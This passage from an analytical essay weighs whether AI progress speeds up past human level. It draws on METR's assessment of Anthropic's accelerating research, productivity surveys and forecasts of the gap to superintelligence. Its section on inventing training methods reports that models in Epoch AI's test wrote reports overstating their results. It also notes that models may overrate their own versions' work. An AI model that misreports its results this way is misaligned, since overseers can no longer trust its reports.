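Unlike the other limits, the shortage of data gets worse because AI has reached human level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that the usual ways of improving training data all rely on what people can already do. Companies select the best human text, pay experts to demonstrate tasks and have models rebuild software that people wrote. Beyond human level, AI has to produce the better examples itself. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce examples better than human ones.

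Genewein and colleagues discuss a more pessimistic idea they call the abstraction barrier. If a modern language model were trained on as much text as now, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, it seems very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Today's models learned such concepts from people and might be unable to invent equally new ones. If so, individual systems could stay near human level in this respect, though large groups of them could still get far more done than people.

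The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because they solved problems within existing subjects. But a whole society took thousands of years to develop the concepts in question, so developing them in a single training run is a demanding test.

Fast progress in areas with plenty of feedback might not carry over to other areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that are useful in the wider economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate alone. Even within AI research, progress could speed up briefly and then slow down. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI is good at improving and half from one that it isn't, reducing the first half to zero would only double overall efficiency.

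### Sandberg's list and the complexity brake

After a workshop where people disagreed widely about how fast intelligence can increase itself, the futurist Anders Sandberg posted seven possible limits on that speed to a mailing list. Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to his post. The table combines the two economic limits, as Loosemore and Goertzel do.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | Did it apply before human level? |
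|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working AGI | Yes, and funding was scarce for decades |
| Gathering information through experiments | More intelligence would find faster experiments | Yes |
| Complexity of the software | AGI could work directly with programming tools, or just move to faster hardware | Yes |
| Hardware needed compared with hardware available | A shortage would slow only the early stages | Yes, severely |
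| Bandwidth, the rate at which parts of a system exchange data | Many research problems can be worked on separately | Yes, in large computers |
| Delays from the speed of light | Electronics leave plenty of room to outpace the brain | Yes, but rarely a problem |

Several of these replies rely on speed. Brain cells exchange signals about once a millisecond, so Loosemore and Goertzel reason that the same design in electronics could run at least 1,000 times as fast. The speed of light allows this, since light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. But the argument depends on the first AGI starting at roughly the speed of the brain. Language models have always run on fast electronic chips, so they already have much of that advantage. Making them another 1,000 times as fast would require much better chips or software, which were supposed to be difficult to achieve.

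In 2011 they could fairly describe funding for AGI as weak and expect it to surge once a system worked, but most of that surge seems to have come before that point. The large cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. If that quadrupled every year, it would pass $11 trillion in 2028, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output. Money could therefore become a tighter limit than it has been recently, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

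Paul Allen's complexity brake, which resembles the software limit on Sandberg's list, is the growing need for specialised knowledge as a field advances. Computer chip research fits this pattern. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

The growing difficulty of research also slows progress before human level, and AI has advanced partly by avoiding it. Engineers never worked out how the brain produces intelligence, and trained large networks instead. This difficulty should slow AI researchers less than human ones. A person may need a decade to master one speciality, whereas a single model can study all of them and then be copied. Genewein and colleagues add that a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or in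 a little over a year at no extra cost if effective compute grows tenfold annually. Running more AI researchers would meet the need for more specialists, but not the need for more experiments.

People could also decide to slow AI down. Genewein and colleagues list accidents, misuse and public opposition as possible reasons, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Such a rule would make going beyond human level slower but no harder. Governments had little reason to impose one when AI could barely read print. They will have much more reason as it overtakes people, though competition between companies and countries will discourage them.

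## What has been measured as AI takes over AI research

AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones, so researchers can start to measure whether progress speeds up or slows down as AI nears the level of human researchers. Most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which gave an outside group unusual access to its internal data in the autumn of 2026.

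### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The outside group was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The assessment took eleven weeks, from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied staffing figures, employee surveys, the computing power used for training, and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

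METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the case. Even those who saw the evidence were unsure what it showed, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

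The main result is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The earlier period starts in March 2024, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
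|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is fairly good. The lower figure for all developers suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting what others have found, but only until it takes the lead.

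Including recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that harder to argue. Still, a single jump and a lasting change of pace can look similar over a short period, and there is only about a year of data since October 2025.

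Epoch AI had already fitted several kinds of curve to public test scores, including straight lines, lines with a break in them and exponentials, and found that progress had accelerated on three measures. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to other work. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered less dramatic explanations, including chance, companies catching up with each other, and a one-off increase in computing power. METR used its access to internal data to check the last of these, and found that training computation had not grown fast enough to explain the change.

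### What a doubled rate means

The 1.9 comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for each model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them the company's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different exams. Each model has an ability A and each test has a difficulty D. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is

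1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where s is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The curve has the same shape as the one behind chess ratings. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should get half marks. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. To look for acceleration, analysts draw one straight line through the scores up to some date and another through the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first.

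At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year would bring the progress that used to take about 23 months. This does not mean that the models have become twice as capable. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which works in a similar way, leading models had been gaining as much each year as they would from a thirtyfold increase in effective compute. Because the scale is logarithmic, at 1.9 times that rate they would gain as much each year as from a 640-fold increase.

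All this assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The true acceleration is smaller than measured if points near the top represent less improvement than points lower down, and larger if they represent more.

### How much more work the faster progress took

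Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026) tries to work out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In this calculation, researchers improve the algorithms while the computing power used for training grows at its old rate. By Ho and colleagues' figures, algorithms had been providing just over half of all progress, so they would have to improve about 2.9 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

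If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed, though she thinks the true figure could be much higher or lower.

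Tenfold here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, including all the reading, thinking and talking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less.

If Cotra is right, research labour has risen tenfold while the pace of progress has only doubled. Each gain then takes about five times as much labour as before but half the time, so AI progress has become faster even though it has also become harder. However, Cotra derived the tenfold figure partly by assuming that ideas get harder to find, so it can't also be evidence that they do. To get that evidence, someone would have to measure separately how much faster the researchers now work.

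### The dispute over self-reported productivity

Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But self-reports have been unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster (METR, 2025). Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. By February 2026, such experiments had become harder to run because developers had come to rely on AI agents (METR, 2026).

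In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted an earlier and much lower figure from Anthropic, a fourfold productivity gain. One natural reading of that figure is that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful, and wrote that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it.

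Greenblatt models progress in AI software as labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same computing power, twelve times the labour would make software research about 3.9 times as fast. If training computation kept growing at its old rate, overall AI progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is more than METR's main estimate. The difference could mean that ideas have become harder to find or that the staff exaggerate, but no published evidence so far shows which.

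Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the typical respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value differ because people use AI for many small jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these figures are too high.

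In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's use of a staff survey to argue that its models were still far from automating research. METR judged that the survey had too few respondents, a misleading framing and answers that were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question posed very little risk, but based this on other evidence. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence, whether they suggest that AI helps little or a lot.

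Counts of code are more objective but hard to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. By the third quarter the daily figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed in September. But AI models tend to write longer programs than people do, and because generating code takes almost no effort, engineers ask for a lot that they would never have bothered to write themselves. If research had sped up close to 45-fold, METR would have measured far more than a doubling.

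### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thinks AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons are redacted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this speed-up a probability below 4 per cent, and they have since brought their forecasts forward.

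Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company will give them more computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, the best amount of computing rises in proportion to labour if the price of computing stays constant. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and Anthropic gives them four times the computing power, research becomes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra computing alone 1.9 times.

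On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55 per cent of the credit and computing gets 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research computing. The remaining 20 per cent has other causes. By Lifland and colleagues' arithmetic, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

METR's point about training computation does not answer this, because Tadepalli is talking about the chips that run experiments. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits Tadepalli's account well.

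The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument, as he accepts, is the assumption that the price of computing power is constant. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic can give researchers more of them only by buying more or by taking them from training and customers. If quadrupling the researchers' productivity had led the company to increase research computing only 1.5-fold, AI would deserve 80 per cent of the combined credit after all. Tadepalli thinks such a small increase is unlikely, because dividing up computing power is one of the main decisions an AI company makes. With *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its computing power. A longer series of these figures could settle much of this question.

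The two estimates also partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's lower figure is the relevant one for that scenario.

The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. One of its thresholds is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, provided that the plausible cause is AI automating research and not growth in computing or other inputs. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from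 one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra thinks the company has now passed the threshold for doubled progress, though that is less clear if Tadepalli is right about computing power.

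### Leading research and inventing methods

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by other versions of themselves. But the rise is steep enough that moderate rating errors would not eliminate it.

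If people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old speed, the company would do only about 1.35 times as much research as it would without AI. A tenfold gain in productivity would therefore require AI to greatly speed up the work people still lead. That is plausible, since a researcher who chooses the question and judges the answer can leave nearly everything in between to AI.

AI systems have done much worse in tests of whether they can manage without that researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they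 already knew of the human method.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, while many human researchers trying to improve training at the same time presumably found nothing as good. A fairer test would give the same task and budget to several typical human researchers. But the models' overstated reports are a problem under any comparison, because a company running thousands of AI researchers would have to check their claims.

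Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

METR's latest tests of public models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), update the group's time horizons with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on the tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to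 design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are compatible with a doubled rate of progress at Anthropic. AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas and decide which results to believe. If that is what is happening, the speedup would last only until people couldn't supply good ideas fast enough, unless the models also became better at finding them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models can find new ideas when a computer can check the result, but only some AI research can be checked that way.

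### Measuring progress past human level

METR found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding applies to a company that can keep buying chips, so it does not show that progress would accelerate with a fixed number of chips.

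Even with these reservations, the data count against the objection that progress won't be rapid after AI reaches human level because people will have used up the accessible ideas by then. If people were about to run out of such ideas, progress should already be slowing. At Anthropic it has sped up, at least on well-specified tasks, although extra computing power and labour may have offset a rise in difficulty.

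If waiting for human decisions is now the slowest part of AI research, taking people out of the process would produce a larger speedup than any measured so far. But if human judgement keeps the research pointed in useful directions, an AI workforce without it might run an enormous number of experiments and learn little from them. Data from 2026 can't distinguish between these cases, because people were still choosing the directions throughout.

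The measures also become less reliable near the top of the human range. Time horizons are based on how long people take to complete tasks. METR had to estimate those times for the longest tasks in the November update, and they don't exist for tasks that nobody can do. The capabilities index has a related problem, because a test can't show further improvement once models get nearly full marks, and people find it hard to write questions that they can't answer themselves.

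Repeating METR's assessment would help with some of this, because a single study can show that the pace has changed but not whether it is still rising. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor its figures. The most useful figures to track would be the computing power used for experiments and the hours of work people still do.

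## How long experts expect the gap after human level to be

Forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence bear directly on the claim, at least if difficulty is measured by elapsed time. But forecasters measure different intervals. Some start when AI can do a typical person's job and others when it can write all of a company's code, and several stop at a level that others would still call human.

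### Surveys of researchers

In a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts how long it would take to get from a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person to one that greatly surpasses every person in most jobs. Respondents had to assume that the first machine would exist at some point. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance that the second would follow within 2 years and a 75 per cent chance within 30.

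A constant chance of about 4.5 per cent a year would produce almost exactly those two answers and a median gap of 15 years. So the respondents do not seem to have expected a burst of progress just after human level, which is when an intelligence explosion should happen.

Enthusiasts also strongly influenced the overall figures. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and their median answer to the 30-year question was 90 per cent. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most cited AI researchers. The 29 who replied gave medians of 5 per cent within 2 years and 50 per cent within 30, so their median gap was about twice as long.

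Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed a much larger group in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress two years after human-level AI. That is double the earlier two-year figure, but the earlier figure was for a machine that surpasses everyone, so the difference does not show that researchers had changed their minds.

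Wording has a large effect on such surveys. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI academics in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year difference must come from how people read the questions. Their answers about the gap after human level may depend just as much on wording.

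### What researchers say in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers had invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through recommendations, so the sample over-represents people who were already interested in the subject.

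The study covers the researchers' reasons more than their dates. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing parts of research and then whole projects, but they disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen doubted for technical reasons that growth would be explosive. Participants named computing power as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

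Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one supposed obstacle after another disappear, and one participant said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress. People who already expect AI research to be automated are also more likely to join these companies, so agreement among company researchers is weaker evidence than it seems.

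Twenty participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release systems that could do AI research, and half of them expected companies to keep such systems to themselves. If that happens, people outside those companies may not know when the gap begins.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts a series of milestones instead of a single step:

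| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all of its researchers too |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best people by twice as much as they surpass the median professional |

The third milestone is the closest to human-level AI, though it is more demanding because the system must match the best experts in every field. The first two come before human level.

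Once the automated coder exists, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which leads to AI systems with better taste. But each improvement needs more research than the last.

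The balance between these effects determines b, which is how long each doubling of AI's speedup to software research takes compared with the one before. The forecasters work out b from three estimates: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the second, they look at how fast AI has crossed the human range on other measures.

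Small changes in b matter a lot. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 13 months when b is 0.7 and nearly nine years when b is 1.2. The model behind AI 2027 used about 0.7, while the December 2025 version has a median of 1.2. In that version, b is below 1 in 38 per cent of simulations and below 0.7 in 17 per cent. The newer model also lets the company's stock of chips grow, so it forecasts faster progress than these values of b alone would imply.

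With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December model gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out what AI might do for chip production and the wider economy, and because companies could turn to research that needs less computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Lifland's median for this step as about two years and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, as about one. Human-level AI lies between the two milestones, so both forecasters must expect a shorter gap after it.

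In August, the group changed the model so that a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this change makes very fast progress less likely.

### The November forecast

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The main reason they changed their minds was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

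They projected that if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it will reach the level of a superhuman researcher between July and the end of 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of AI tasks gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. These estimates leave out any further speed-up from automation. The group also used its full model, keeping only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it moved later when the group also required AI's contribution to have been small in May.

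The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods rely on data about the same company, some of it from staff who may overrate their own productivity. Most of the methods also forecast only when AI will take over AI research, so they are of little use for estimating the gap after human level. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, less than a year separates them, but most of that time is still the last stretch before human level.

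METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the version of the model that relied on time horizons, because one uncertain setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so it cannot forecast what happens after automation.

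By August, the AI Futures Project had added methods that depend less on this setting. One uses Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 100%. The automated coder would need to make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. If the gain doubles every five months, it would reach 1,900% in about 21 months, in May 2028.

### Forecasts by individuals

Several recent forecasts come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The guests were John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines), Beren Millidge (Zyphra) and Charlie O'Neill (Baseten). 张 reports their forecasts in a Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

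Patel asked when AI would be able to do a remote office worker's job, including complex projects lasting a month. Schulman expected a usable but uneven version in about a year, and AI better than top experts at all intellectual work in three or four years. Millidge expected the remote worker in three years and the better-than-expert AI in about five. O'Neill expected the remote worker in about a year if its tools were easy for software to use, and the better-than-expert AI in five to ten years. The gaps between the two stages therefore range from roughly two to nine years.

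O'Neill also thinks automating AI research is basically equivalent to superintelligence, because so many tasks require a system to keep learning and handle very long records. On that view, full automation of AI research comes at the end of the gap, whereas Patel and the AI Futures Project put it near the beginning.

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Later that year, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expected automated research to then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would soon equal the best experts in every field, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

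AI's success in mathematics was a major reason. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only part of that. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so Patel argues that the persistence and wide knowledge AI showed in mathematics should be even more useful in AI research. His argument is good for research where ideas can be tested quickly and reliably, but weaker where the problem is deciding what to test.

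Three days later, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His reason was that automation could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of labour going into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He was counting from the systems of November 2026, not from human-level AI, so if the forecast came true, AI would go the rest of the way to human level and then on to superintelligence within that one year.

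Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same question on 27 November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that is when the gap would begin, so it does not show that Erdil expects a long gap.

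The table lists the forecasts that give a gap or allow a rough calculation of one.

| Forecaster and date | Start | End | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Does most jobs as well as a typical person | Far surpasses everyone in most jobs | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Survey |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Human-level AI | Explosive progress | 20% within 2 years | Survey |
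| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Model and judgement |
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | Model and judgement |
| Schulman, September 2026 | Usable remote worker | Better than top experts at all intellectual work | 2–3 years | Judgement |
| Millidge, September 2026 | Remote worker | Same | About 2 years | Judgement |
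| O'Neill, September 2026 | Remote worker | Same | 4–9 years | Judgement |
| Patel, November 2026 | Equals the best AI researchers | Equals the best experts in every field | Little more than a year | Judgement |

Recent forecasts give much shorter gaps than the old survey did, partly because several forecasters now use an earlier end point. Patel's is AI that equals the best experts, which is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence. The forecasts by Lifland and Kokotajlo start before human level and run all the way to superintelligence, so they are the clearest evidence that some people expect a short gap.

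### Why some expect a short gap

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that one will happen. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the research, the limitations of current systems, such as their need for large amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly. In the model, this disagreement is largely about whether b is below 1.

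People also disagree about whether current methods of building AI can lead to better ones. O'Neill worries that today's methods may produce learners far from the best possible, and that AI systems built with them may be unable to discover the replacement. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering within a few years, which would make experiments much easier to run, but doubts that this would make the models dramatically different in nature.

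Millidge is concerned that AI might do well on everything people test and still struggle with other tasks, though Millidge thinks this is unlikely to last. Even after AI could in principle learn almost any job, it would not master many specialised areas until someone devoted computing power to them. This would lengthen the gap if superintelligence means being superhuman at nearly everything, but it would matter less to someone who cares only about AI research.

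It is also unclear whether reaching human level early makes a short gap more likely. It does in the December model, where 35 per cent of the simulations in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027 have a b below the AI 2027 value, about twice the overall share. This is partly because some settings make automation more effective both before and after that point. Kokotajlo is not sure the pattern is right, because if human-level AI arrives later, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the following step extremely fast.

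### How well earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won one that July. Williams is sceptical that superintelligence will arrive soon, but concedes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

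Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too fast in some respects and too slow in others. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a world that went from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. They thought that was the most likely year, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By early 2026, the group estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It raised this estimate to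 between 70 and 90 per cent in August. In November, METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved accordingly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give the change from late 2029 to mid-2028.

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
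| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The later date at the start of 2026 came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. With median settings, the December 2025 version moved the forecast for AI that surpasses human programmers from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up its own development less before coding was fully automated. METR's later finding suggests that this correction was too large. The forecasts shifted by several years within 18 months, which shows how uncertain the dates are.

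Others also think the latest swing has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. When progress is accelerating, a small error in estimating the rate of acceleration can move a predicted date by years. Mowshowitz still expects much more capable systems to follow quickly once AI can do all AI research.

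All of these records cover progress toward human level. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve while people directed the research may still be wrong about what happens when AI directs it, and nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of that.
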